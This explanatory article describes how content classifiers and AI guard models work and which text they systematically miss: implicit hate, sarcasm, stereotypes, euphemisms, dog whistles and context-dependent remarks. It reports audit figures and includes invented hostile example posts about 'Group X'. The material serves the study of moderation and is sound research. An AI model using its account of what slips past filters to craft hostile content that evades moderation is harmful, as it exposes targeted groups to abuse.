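# Kinds of text that automated content classifiers systematically miss

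## How content classifiers work and why some text escapes them

A content classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Social media platforms run classifiers on posts, newspapers on reader comments, and AI companies on chatbot conversations, because there is far too much text for people to read. When a classifier puts a text in a forbidden category, it flags the text. Depending on the system, the flag removes the text, hides it until someone has checked it, or places it in a queue for a human moderator. Unflagged text normally goes through, and no employee looks at it unless a user complains.

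The rules behind the categories are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's. A classifier has to reduce all of this to a yes or no for each text. It can flag a harmless text (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to flag a text that belongs to the category (a false negative, or miss). Misses are harder to notice because people whose posts disappear can complain, while a missed text looks like the harmless ones in the logs.

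### From text to flag

Four types of classifier are in use, and large systems often combine them. An invented reply under a local news story reads, "Another Group X family on our road. Time to sell up." Most readers will take it as hostile to Group X, although it contains no insult.

The oldest type of classifier is the word list. The program compares each word of a text with a stored list of slurs, threats and obscenities, and flags the text if it finds a match, without using a score or threshold. Text that contains no listed word passes. Such filters are precise for overt insults but have low recall, so they catch only a small share of what they should. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists sarcasm, metaphor and coded language among the things they miss. Platforms still seem to use them as a first layer. In *Silencing Empowerment,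 Allowing Bigotry*, an audit of the live-streaming site Twitch, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) noticed that some messages disappeared before they reached the site's machine-learning filter. Most of these messages contained particular slurs, and the auditors inferred that Twitch applies a blocklist first.

An encoder classifier is a smaller language model that outputs a category score. Developers train it by running thousands of labelled texts through it and adjusting its internal weights until the scores match the labels as closely as they can. To score the reply, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token that depends on the tokens around it. It also computes a list for a special marker that stands for the whole text, and a final layer turns that list into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The system flags any text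 that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the operator. If the reply about selling up scores 0.08 and the threshold is 0.5, the system doesn't flag it. A threshold of 0.05 would catch the reply, along with every harmless comment that scores between 0.05 and 0.5.

The score is easily mistaken for a probability. Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, has been the best-known scorer of this kind. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such comments are toxic. Researchers chose their own thresholds for each study and often did not report them. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition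 Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. It usually screens what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Most guard models use a fixed taxonomy, a built-in list of harm categories, and *LPG* (2026) describes how such lists diverge from the rules that particular businesses need. Newer guard models take the rule as an input. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that takes a plain-language question along with the content and returns a single continuous safety score. For the reply above, an operator might ask whether the text expresses hostility toward an ethnic group, and would again compare the score with a threshold. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a custom written policy, uses a default taxonomy if none is given,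 and can write out its reasoning before the verdict.

The last type is a general language model, the kind that powers chatbots, with a written policy in its instructions. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) does this with a single prompt. The prompt defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is somewhat likely to make the reader leave a discussion, offers lettered options from "very toxic" down to "not toxic", and appends the comment. An answer that begins with A or B counts as a flag. The operator has no numerical threshold to adjust, so the wording of the options determines how strict the classifier is.

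These types differ most in how they use the policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier trained on labelled examples is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from similarities among the texts that people labelled unsafe. OpenAI's policy-reading guard model takes both the policy and the text as input. This makes it more flexible, but not always more accurate. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Policy-reading models are also slow and need a lot of compute, so for subjects such as self-harm OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model will examine. In such a system, the reasoning model examines the reply about selling up only if the small classifier selects it first.

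### Counting the errors

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained an encoder classifier, the 2019 model RoBERTa-base, on 20,000 items from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from about fifty news sites. They tested it on 4,000 others. Each comment in the collection carries a toxicity score, and they counted a comment as toxic if that score was 0.5 or more. The human judgement that a test treats as correct is the gold label. A table that crosses gold labels with the classifier's output is a confusion matrix, and theirs came out like this:

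| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic by gold label | 196 | 120 | 316 |
| Not toxic by gold label | 118 | 3,566 | 3,684 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that agree with the gold label, (196 + 3,566) / 4,000, or 94%. Recall is the share of truly toxic comments that the classifier flags, 196 / 316, or 62%. The miss rate is one minus recall, so the classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are truly toxic, 196 / 314, which is also 62%. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier wrongly flags, 118 / 3,684, or 3.2%.

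Accuracy looks high here because toxic comments are rare. They make up 7.9% of the test set, so a program that flagged nothing would be right 92.1% of the time. The trained classifier beats that by about two percentage points. It missed 38% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. Dhara and Sheth take the similar numbers of false alarms (118) and misses (120) as a sign that the model leans toward neither error. That is true of the counts, but the rates are more useful to anyone concerned about misses.

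Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and systems in operation sit at very different points. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from Bluesky, labelled them by hand under Bluesky's policy, and compared the platform's own moderation with several models. The results for that sample:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation (software and staff) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
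| Gemini 3.5, full written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4, full written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6, full written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own taxonomy | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 4, full written policy | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Bluesky's system made no mistakes when it acted, but it rarely acted. The general models, which date from 2026, caught at most about two thirds of the unsafe posts. These figures are rough because the sample had fewer than thirty unsafe posts, so a single post shifts recall by about four percentage points. Many of the posts also combine text with images, and several of Bluesky's labels concern nudity or gore. The figures don't cover the stronger general models released since.

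Changing a prompt can also trade precision for recall, as changing a threshold does. When the same researchers replaced the written policy with typical examples of moderated posts, Gemma 4's recall on the random sample rose from 0.67 to 0.92 and its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31.

### Random and systematic misses

A systematic miss is one that recurs for a particular kind of text, so it does not average out however many texts the system processes. The Civil Comments classifier has a miss rate of 38%, but that figure doesn't show which toxic comments it misses. If the misses were random, someone who posted five toxic comments would get all five past the classifier less than 1% of the time (0.38⁵ ≈ 0.008). If the misses were concentrated in one style of writing, a person who always wrote that way would get every comment through.

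As far as Dhara and Sheth could tell, the 120 misses in their study were of this sort. They describe them as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, and the false alarms as political or emotional comments with strong trigger words. They also applied attribution methods, which estimate how far each word pushed the score up or down. The push came from a single word in the false alarms, but was weak and spread across the sentence in the misses. They selected representative cases and did not count, so the pattern is plausible but its frequency is unknown.

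Shukla and colleagues audited AutoMod, Twitch's automatic chat filter, by sending messages from four research datasets to streams that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 6 to 7% in two datasets of implicit hate, which is hostility toward a group without slurs, threats or open insult. In one trial, AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers sent them all again mixed with 100 harmless ones.

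That repetition rules out chance in the individual decisions, but a program with fixed outputs could still miss an arbitrary scatter of texts. The content of the missed texts is better evidence that the misses are systematic. When the auditors had a language model search those texts for swear words, it found none in 89.8% of them.

Classifiers also miss text for reasons other than subtlety. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that most resembled posts the platform had already labelled, and judged 34.6% of them to be violations. This resemblance suggests that some of the platform's misses come from a cautious setting or patchy coverage.

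### Why the same kinds of text keep escaping

Much of the problem begins with how training data is collected. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, so labeling a random sample yields few hateful examples. To find more with less labeling, researchers often search for words that hateful posts tend to contain. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 used keyword search, more than any other method. This search leaves out hostile posts that lack the chosen words, so a model trained on the results has no examples of them. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) attributes the link between keywords and labels to this sampling step and predicts that it will affect any classifier trained on the data.

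If keyword sampling has skewed a classifier's training, the classifier would do well on test data from the same search and badly on data from a different one. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), a report on a shared competition in hate speech detection, cites a finding that the models with the best scores on keyword-sampled data did substantially worse on test sets that used other keywords. Classifiers can also inherit the blind spots of older tools. Wang, Caines and Hutchings found seven datasets whose makers chose texts by a score threshold, in some cases using scores from Perspective. When only high-scoring texts are included, the texts that the older tool missed are also missing from the newer tool's training data.

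A classifier trained on such data can do well by treating slurs and swear words as a sign that text is offensive. Shukla and colleagues found that a sensitive word was usually enough to make AutoMod block a message, whether it was hostile or kind. They took 110 messages that AutoMod had missed, checked by hand that each was offensive and free of slurs, and replaced the neutral name of the group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then caught all 110. They also had a language model write harmless educational or supportive sentences containing sensitive terms. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of those at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one.

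Language models depend on cues such as profanity in a more complicated way. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of HateCheck, a standard test suite, by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. They then tested Perspective, the guard model Llama Guard 3, and small general models of 8 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The systems did worst on hateful sentences without profanity and profane sentences without hate. When the researchers masked the swear words in hateful sentences, every system recognised fewer of them as hateful, and Perspective's results fell furthest. The researchers acknowledge that part of this drop is an artefact, because masking a word sometimes makes the sentence no longer hateful.

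The researchers also ran the reverse test, appending a general swear word to clean sentences. This caused many false alarms on harmless sentences, more from the larger models than from the smaller ones. On hateful sentences, the added swearing changed the language models' results little. So these models did not simply need a swear word to flag hate, and the profanity cue explains their false alarms better than their misses. Llama Guard 3 was the most robust in both directions, which the researchers attributed to its specialised training. These results do not establish how a much larger current model would behave.

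Some texts cannot be judged from their words alone. "You would know" can be harmless or vicious, depending on the comment it answers. Perspective scores each text without the parent comment or the thread, and *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most detection systems still do the same. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests, particularly for the label "rude", since a reply may depend on what it answers. If missing context causes the misses, they should be more common among replies, and some should disappear when the system also receives the earlier comment. The Twitch auditors repeated 100 messages with harmless ones mixed in and concluded that AutoMod does not use the conversation. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones and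 gave no reason to change a verdict.

Context also includes what a community knows about itself. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how members of a targeted group and outsiders rate the same posts. Outsiders more often overlooked harm that members saw in posts about Asians, but they gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. If the gold labels come from outsiders, a classifier can miss the same harm they miss and still score well on the test.

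A reader can understand the reply about selling up without seeing the thread. Its two sentences give the writer's reason for selling, and most readers know that people sell when they expect a neighbourhood to decline. The classifier fails to draw that conclusion. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes this dependence on outside world knowledge as one of the things that make implied hate hard to detect. Surface wording can also make a hostile sentence look harmless. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, examined which words had led to misses and found that "lucky", "brave", "strong" and "respect" pushed hostile sentences toward a harmless verdict. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found the same weakness in the language models used as moderators in mid-2025. They were excellent on overtly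 unsafe content, but the paper reports that "their performance collapses when faced with implicit language".

A classifier can miss a text because it fails to make an inference or because it lacks context. The resulting errors look similar, and it takes an experiment to tell them apart. For a text like the reply above, adding the thread should help the classifier little, but stating the unspoken premise should help a great deal. The section on exclusionary arguments describes an experiment that supplies such missing steps.

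Finally, the policy may not cover the text. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a post mocking a woman's serious physical injury that broke the bullying rules only because the woman was identifiable. The same caption on a picture of a fictional character would have been allowed, which the Board called a gap in the policy. In a 2022 case, the Board found that Meta had wrongly left up a hateful post, and asked the company to tell reviewers that the rules forbid even implicit references to protected groups when people would reasonably understand them. Misses of this kind can be recognized because careful human reviewers who apply the same rule also let the text through.

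Classifiers can also miss text when researchers use them to detect a category they were not built for. Jigsaw defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. A courteous argument for excluding Group X may not meet that definition, yet Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech without acknowledging the difference.

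In the Bluesky tests, Llama Guard 4's recall among the posts that resembled moderated ones rose only from 0.47 with its built-in taxonomy to 0.52 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4, the general model from which Meta derived Llama Guard 4, reached 0.93 with the same policy. Using the wrong policy therefore accounted for a small part of the guard model's shortfall. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the rest to training on a fixed taxonomy, which makes a model hard to steer by prompt.

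### Whether the missing ingredient is intent

A more radical explanation is that the text alone doesn't contain the information needed to classify it. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue that most platform policies and legal definitions make abuse depend on a person's state of mind, usually the speaker's, which software cannot reliably establish from words. They conclude that such systems routinely miss abuse and raise false alarms, and will continue to do so until they receive more and different kinds of information.

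Their evidence is a review of research in the field. Of 42 papers that introduce abuse datasets, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators, the people who label the text, and 15 gave annotators some context. Only three did both and also asked who the target was. They also looked for ten kinds of context in 168 papers on detection methods. The most common was information about the author's account, which 16 papers used. They illustrate the result with ToxicBERT, an encoder classifier that flags a joking threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes.

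The first premise is weaker than it seems. The TikTok policy that Wang, Koneru and colleagues quote covers content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so an attack counts whatever its author intended. The Instagram policy they quote uses intent to excuse people who repeat hateful speech in order to challenge it. A classifier that fails to apply this exception produces a false alarm, not a miss. The link to intent is even weaker in research, where Wang, Caines and Hutchings found a reference to intent in 36% of the definitions that dataset makers reported. Wang, Koneru and colleagues acknowledge that some frameworks judge content by its observable harm, and that human readers also find intent hard to establish.

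That last concession is more important than they acknowledge, because a test counts a miss only when a human annotator has called the text hateful. In 27 of the 42 dataset papers, there is no sign that annotators were given anything beyond the text. If they could recognise the hostility from the words and their knowledge of the world, the classifier cannot have missed it for lack of access to the author's state of mind. Annotators may have guessed wrong, but then the error is in the gold label, which the section on test sets covers.

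Human moderators are often no better placed than the software to judge intent. Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because this makes review less subjective and keeps it scalable, and that under its rules on dangerous organisations it removes content when the user's intention is unclear. In a 2025 case about a poem that was spread over a series of images and used slurs in a permissible way, the Board found that the reviewer could not see the whole series and was not allowed to assess intent. The hateful post of 2022 drew 397 user reports, but no reviewer escalated it, and only reviewers at the escalation level may weigh intent. Meta has also said that it could not immediately extend such context-specific assessment of satire to its ordinary moderators.

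A person reading the same text under the same rules would draw the inferences that the classifier missed, but still wouldn't know the author's intent. Showing missed text to a human reader is therefore a practical way to sort misses. If the reader catches it, the classifier failed to draw a conclusion from the words. If the reader also passes it, the information or the rule was missing.

When a group uses a slur about itself and an opponent uses the same slur, the difference lies in who is speaking, so a classifier that sees only the words must treat both alike. Wang, Koneru and colleagues propose giving systems the conversation and the user's history, which would reduce users' privacy somewhat. They also propose that platforms ask people about their purpose before they post, though a hostile author could lie. The Oversight Board (2024) recommends letting people who appeal a removal explain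 what a moderator may have misread, such as satire. This helps with wrongful removals but not with hostile posts that stayed up, because whoever wrote them has no removal to appeal.

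## Sarcasm and irony

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) defines an ironic statement as one whose intended meaning is opposite to its literal meaning or at odds with it. Sarcasm is the more pointed kind of irony. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) separates the two by whether the writer is criticising the person addressed, but many datasets put both under one label. Although neither breaks a platform's rules in itself, a classifier that relies on literal meaning can mistake the writer's attitude for its opposite.

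The sentence "Thank you for getting back to me so quickly" is sincere when a customer sends it to a repair shop that answered within ten minutes, but it is a complaint when the shop took six weeks. The second shop recognizes the sarcasm because it knows that the customer is aware of the wait and that nobody considers six weeks quick. A classifier used to find complaints that receives only the sentence gives both messages the same score, so it misclassifies one of them at any threshold. The date of the customer's first message would supply the missing fact, but the classifier would still have to infer the sarcasm from it.

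*The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) pairs sincere and ironic uses of the same phrase from Nigerian public discourse. The Pidgin phrase "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but a condemnation when said to a mechanic who has just returned a car that is still faulty after a third repair. Achi gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each situation, and the model judged irony correctly in 28 of 29 items. However, Achi wrote and labelled the items alone, and the descriptions were fuller than anything a moderation system normally receives. The result suggests that this 2025 model could infer irony when told the situation.

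Other sarcasm has cues in the text. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested models on invented posts about academic research. One post praises a classroom mindfulness study that raised scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test, calling it "exactly the kind of robust, scalable impact we need". To recognise the sarcasm, a reader has to notice the exaggeration and know that 0.8 points is next to nothing. Only 11 of 59 models recognised it, and the rest took the post for genuine praise. In speech, many of the cues are in tone and facial expression, so a transcript can leave only words that seem positive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SarcasmReasoner*, give the example of someone who says "Oh, that's just great" in a flat voice while rolling their eyes.

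### Where the labels come from

Researchers get gold labels for sarcasm from authors, readers or tags, and each method produces different false labels. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) calls a tweet intended sarcasm if its author meant it sarcastically, and perceived sarcasm if a reader takes it as sarcastic.

To collect labels from authors, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, explain the sarcasm, and rephrase the sarcastic tweet literally. Authors can misremember what they meant or use the word "sarcastic" loosely, so the researchers applied quality checks, and a linguist threw out tweets with unclear explanations. This left 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic submissions. Even after these checks, an author can truthfully label a tweet sarcastic when nothing in it would tell anyone else, and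 a classifier that passes the tweet is then counted as having missed sarcasm.

To see how common this is, Oprea and Magdy had three readers label each tweet in a test portion, and took the majority view:

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that the writers meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets the readers thought were sarcastic, 45% were sincere. If the writers' own labels were the standard, a classifier that agreed with these readers on every tweet would therefore seem to miss 30% of the sarcastic tweets.

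The readers did not agree much with one another either. Their pairwise kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.36 and 0.39. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) describes poor annotation quality in a dataset that its own authors had helped to build, and attributes this mainly to the difficulty of the task. Labels can also depend on the reader's background. Oprea and Magdy cite an experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled, and disagreed with the Americans more than the Americans disagreed among themselves. One remedy is to collect labels from both writers and readers. For the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, introduced in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), 128 people wrote replies to described situations and rated their own sarcasm, and 512 others then rated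 the same replies.

Tags are the easiest source of labelled sarcasm. Many Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and Twitter users have used hashtags such as #sarcasm. A program can collect millions of these posts, remove the tag from the text and keep it as the label. This produces false positives when people write about sarcasm instead of using it, and false negatives when sarcastic writers leave the tag off. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) describes a Reddit corpus of 533 million comments, of which 1.3 million carry the "/s" label. It puts wrongly tagged comments at 1% of the dataset and untagged sarcasm at 2%. If the 2% rate holds for the whole corpus, more than ten million sarcastic comments are untagged, about eight times as many as the tag marks.

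Tagged comments are also an unrepresentative sample. People add "/s" when they fear that readers will take them literally, so deleting the tag may remove the only cue to the sarcasm. In an older Twitter dataset that Oprea and Magdy re-examined, annotators saw the tweets without their hashtags and judged 58% of the tagged ones not to be sarcastic. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm has a sarcasm hashtag.

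All this limits the score any system can be expected to reach. Gole and Miranskyy report that five people who labelled a political subset of the Reddit corpus matched the "/s" labels 83% of the time on average. Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, also reached 83% after training on that subset. The human average doesn't show how much of the remaining 17% is human error and how much is bad labels.

### What the tests show

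Most sarcasm studies report macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision and recall for one category:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. If 35 of 500 comments are sarcastic, a program that labels every comment sincere has an accuracy of 93%. Its F1 is 0.96 for the sincere comments and 0 for the sarcastic ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.48.

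Li and colleagues tested models that process text, sound and video together on MUStARD++, a set of 1,202 English utterances, half of them sarcastic. The best model without training for the task, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-Omni-30B, had a macro-F1 of 63.13%. A support vector machine, an older statistical method that learns a boundary between two categories from labelled examples, scored 70.14%. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, first on the larger model's explanations of correct answers and then with rewards for correct answers backed by evidence present in the clip. Its score rose from 54.64% to 72.13%. Its two-point lead over the support vector machine is slight, amounting to only a few of the about 180 test utterances. The reward for evidence also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

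Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, found a wider gap in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. They trained DistilBERT, a compact encoder classifier from 2019, on English headlines and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones. It classified 84% of the test headlines correctly. Llama 3.1 with a few examples in its prompt was the best of four open general models, at 62%. Guessing would give 50%.

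The comparison favours DistilBERT because it was the only model trained on headlines from the same collection. The sarcastic headlines in that collection come from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and the others from HuffPost, so a trained model can learn to tell the two publications' styles apart without learning much about sarcasm. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the headlines into Hinglish, and two human checkers found 15% of a sample unsatisfactory. The language mix doesn't fully explain the general models' difficulty, since none of them exceeded 70% on the English originals.

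The most alarming figure comes from Bengali. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had four chatbots label social media comments for sarcasm and hatefulness, and compared the output with human labels on 500 of them. They report that the chatbots missed 75% of the sarcastic comments and 79.9% of the hateful ones. The number of comments that each labeller marked:

| Labeller | Sarcastic | Hateful |
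|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 35 | 46 |
| Claude | 33 | 26 |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 9 |
| Grok | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini | 2 | 11 |

The chatbots marked 13.5 comments as sarcastic on average, 61% fewer than the humans did. For hateful comments, the shortfall is 70%. These are minimum miss rates, because the chatbots may have marked some comments that the humans considered sincere. The reported 75% would follow if about nine of the 13.5 were right on average, which is possible, but the paper does not explain how it matched the chatbots' answers to the human labels comment by comment. It also gives the ratio of chatbot to human sarcasm labels as 0.25 in one place and 0.38 in another, and only 0.38 fits the counts.

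Even a correctly computed 75% would be imprecise, because with 35 sarcastic comments, sampling error alone allows a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 86%. The average also hides the difference between Gemini, which marked two comments as sarcastic, and Claude, which marked nearly as many as the humans did, though not necessarily the same ones. On a larger shared sample, the four chatbots' agreement about sarcasm was no better than chance, and all four never labeled the same comment sarcastic.

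Part of the shortfall may come from the instructions. The guidelines told annotators to answer "No" when a comment was unclear, and the chatbots' prompt also told them to prefer neutral labels where appropriate, which works like a high threshold for answering "Yes". Pramanik and colleagues argue that this default caused the misses more than any one model's weakness did, but they did not run the same chatbots without it. Classifiers trained on the chatbots' labels showed the same effect. BanglaBERT, a Bengali encoder classifier, reached an accuracy of 0.94 and a macro-F1 of 0.48 for sarcasm against the human labels, almost exactly what a program that always answers "No" would score.

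Haman's text-only test shows more clearly how much models differ. Across the 59 low-cost models, recall averaged 52% for sarcastic criticism and at least 93% for each of the other four categories, which included sincere praise and sincere criticism. For the middle half of the models, recall on sarcasm ranged from 14% to 93%. On 500 harder posts, all of which GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified, Llama 3.2 3B recognised 4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick recognised all of them.

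These posts were easier to judge than real ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and Haman kept only those that these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all labeled the same way. The perfect scores therefore show agreement with stronger models on clear, self-contained cases. Haman ran the tests in September 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 very likely handle such cases too, but the scores are little evidence of how those models would do on real posts whose sarcasm depends on an earlier comment or a local event.

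### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

SarcasmBench, a 2024 comparison, is now mainly of historical interest. According to Achi, it found that GPT-4 did worse than smaller models trained for the task, and that prompting a model to reason step by step could lower its score. The proposed explanation was that people grasp sarcasm as a whole rather than working it out in logical steps.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RAM-SD* that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, detected sarcasm much less well when prompted to reason step by step. Its average macro-F1 over four English datasets was 67.75% with a plain prompt and 55.67% with a step-by-step one. Another prompting method, Chain of Contradiction, reached 70.73% with the same model, and the researchers' own system reached 77.74%. Their system shows GPT-4o similar examples with their labels, chooses a plan for the type of sarcasm, and has separate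 copies of the model examine the literal meaning, the background knowledge and the rhetoric before another copy makes the final classification.

That system also works in steps, so working in steps cannot itself be the problem. A general request to reason may keep a model focused on the literal content, whereas the better methods direct it to the mismatch. Li and colleagues found a modest effect in the other direction with a newer model. The thinking version of Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 63.13% on MUStARD++, compared with 60.77% for the ordinary version, and 64.53% compared with 61.24% on Chinese stand-up comedy. The 2024 warning is therefore a poor guide to models trained to reason.

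### Mockery that passes and mockery that gets flagged

In content moderation, reading sarcasm literally leads classifiers both to miss hostile posts and to flag harmless ones. For example, a classifier that considers only the literal wording passes this invented post: "Lovely, a Group X family next door. I was getting tired of owning a bicycle." The post contains no insult and opens with a friendly word. To see the hostility, a reader has to recognize that nobody tires of owning a bicycle and supply the stereotype that Group X steals.

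Another invented post reads, "Of course Group X are all thieves. That must be why one of them ran after me to return my wallet." The writer is ridiculing the stereotype, but the first sentence states it outright, so a classifier that reacts to a group's name beside a hostile word will flag the post. Real comments also state the views they mock. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, quote a Reddit user mocking segregationists with a sentence that, taken literally, defends segregation: "It's not segregation if it's done for the 'right' reason".

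A sarcasm detector would not be enough to correct these errors, because both invented posts are sarcastic. They differ in whether the writer is mocking Group X or the people who despise it. Still, because people sometimes express implicit hate through irony, researchers have hoped that training a classifier on sarcasm would help it find hidden hostility. Cabrera and colleagues tested this with an encoder classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model. They trained it first on about 104,000 Reddit comments labeled for sarcasm, then on a corpus of implicit and explicit hate, and finally on ETHOS, a small set of hateful and harmless comments.

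On ETHOS, recall rose from 76.9% to 86.6%, and precision also rose. The paper attributes the gain to the sarcasm training, but its sample totals show that the comparison model was trained only on ETHOS. The improved model was also trained on sarcasm data and about 21,000 extra examples from the hate corpus, and either addition could have produced the gain.

The test on implicit hate alone is more relevant, and in that test the classifier missed more after sarcasm training. Recall fell from 72.9% to 66.1%, while precision rose from 50.4% to 59.2%. AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging, and it barely changed, from 0.694 to 0.699. Sarcasm training therefore made the classifier less likely to flag implicit hate, but hardly better at distinguishing it from harmless text.

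## Hostility conveyed by stereotype, euphemism and coded terms

Irony is only one way to leave the hostile part of a message unsaid. How hard an implicitly hateful text is to classify depends on what the reader has to add to it. The writers of these invented examples are all hostile to Group X, and none of them uses a slur or an insult:

| Form | Example | What the reader must supply |
|---|---|---|
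| Stereotype | "Group X opened a shop next door, so I bought a second lock." | The belief that Group X steals |
| Euphemism | "The school has become very 'vibrant', so we're moving our daughter." | That "vibrant" means many pupils are from Group X |
| Dog whistle | "Term Y paid for this film, as usual." | That insiders use Term Y, an ordinary word to everyone else, for Group X |
| Metaphor | "They got in through one crack, and now they're in every wall of the town." | The comparison of people to vermin |
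| Event | "Group X has forgotten Event Z. Somebody should remind them." | That a mob attacked Group X at Event Z |

These forms of hostility call for different remedies. Stereotypes are common knowledge, so a language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text has the information it needs to infer the hostility. It can work out metaphors from their wording and many euphemisms from context, as when the rest of the sentence shows that the writer dislikes whatever "vibrant" stands for. But it can't infer the insider meaning of Term Y if it has never been given examples of insiders using it. To understand an allusion to an event, the model must know about the event, which may be widely documented or known only in one town.

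### Two ways of sorting implicit hate

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) sorts implicit hate into six categories by what a message does. White grievance presents the majority as the real victims of racism. Incitement to violence includes praise for hate groups and their ideologies. Inferiority language ranks one group below another. Irony is the fourth category. Stereotypes and misinformation tie a group to crime or terrorism, or deny historical atrocities. Threats and intimidation include calls to take away a group's rights, such as a demand to end all immigration by Group X. That example borders on the soft hate discussed in a later section. The six categories covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in the paper's sample.

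To learn why classifiers fail, ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 texts that their best classifier had missed. In 25, the difficulty was how the text presented a person or group, for example a headline that gives the religion of three convicted men. In 19, it was an unstated link between two harmless statements, as in "I like him and he's white". Colloquial or idiomatic phrases accounted for 17, coded symbols for 15, irony for 15, common-sense knowledge for 11 and metaphor for 7. These add up to 109, so some texts must have had more than one difficulty. A perfect list of coded symbols would have helped with at most 15 of the 100 texts, and most of the others used ordinary words.

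*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts comments by the information needed to judge them. The intent of a "shallow" comment is visible on the surface. A "targeted" comment contains a clue to a person, place, time or event, and the reader has to work out whom it attacks. A "context-dependent" comment stays ambiguous until the reader knows the situation. A well-worn stereotype is usually shallow, and the remark about Event Z is targeted. Three experienced comment moderators applied the scheme to two English and two Chinese datasets, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.70, so people can tell the categories apart fairly well.

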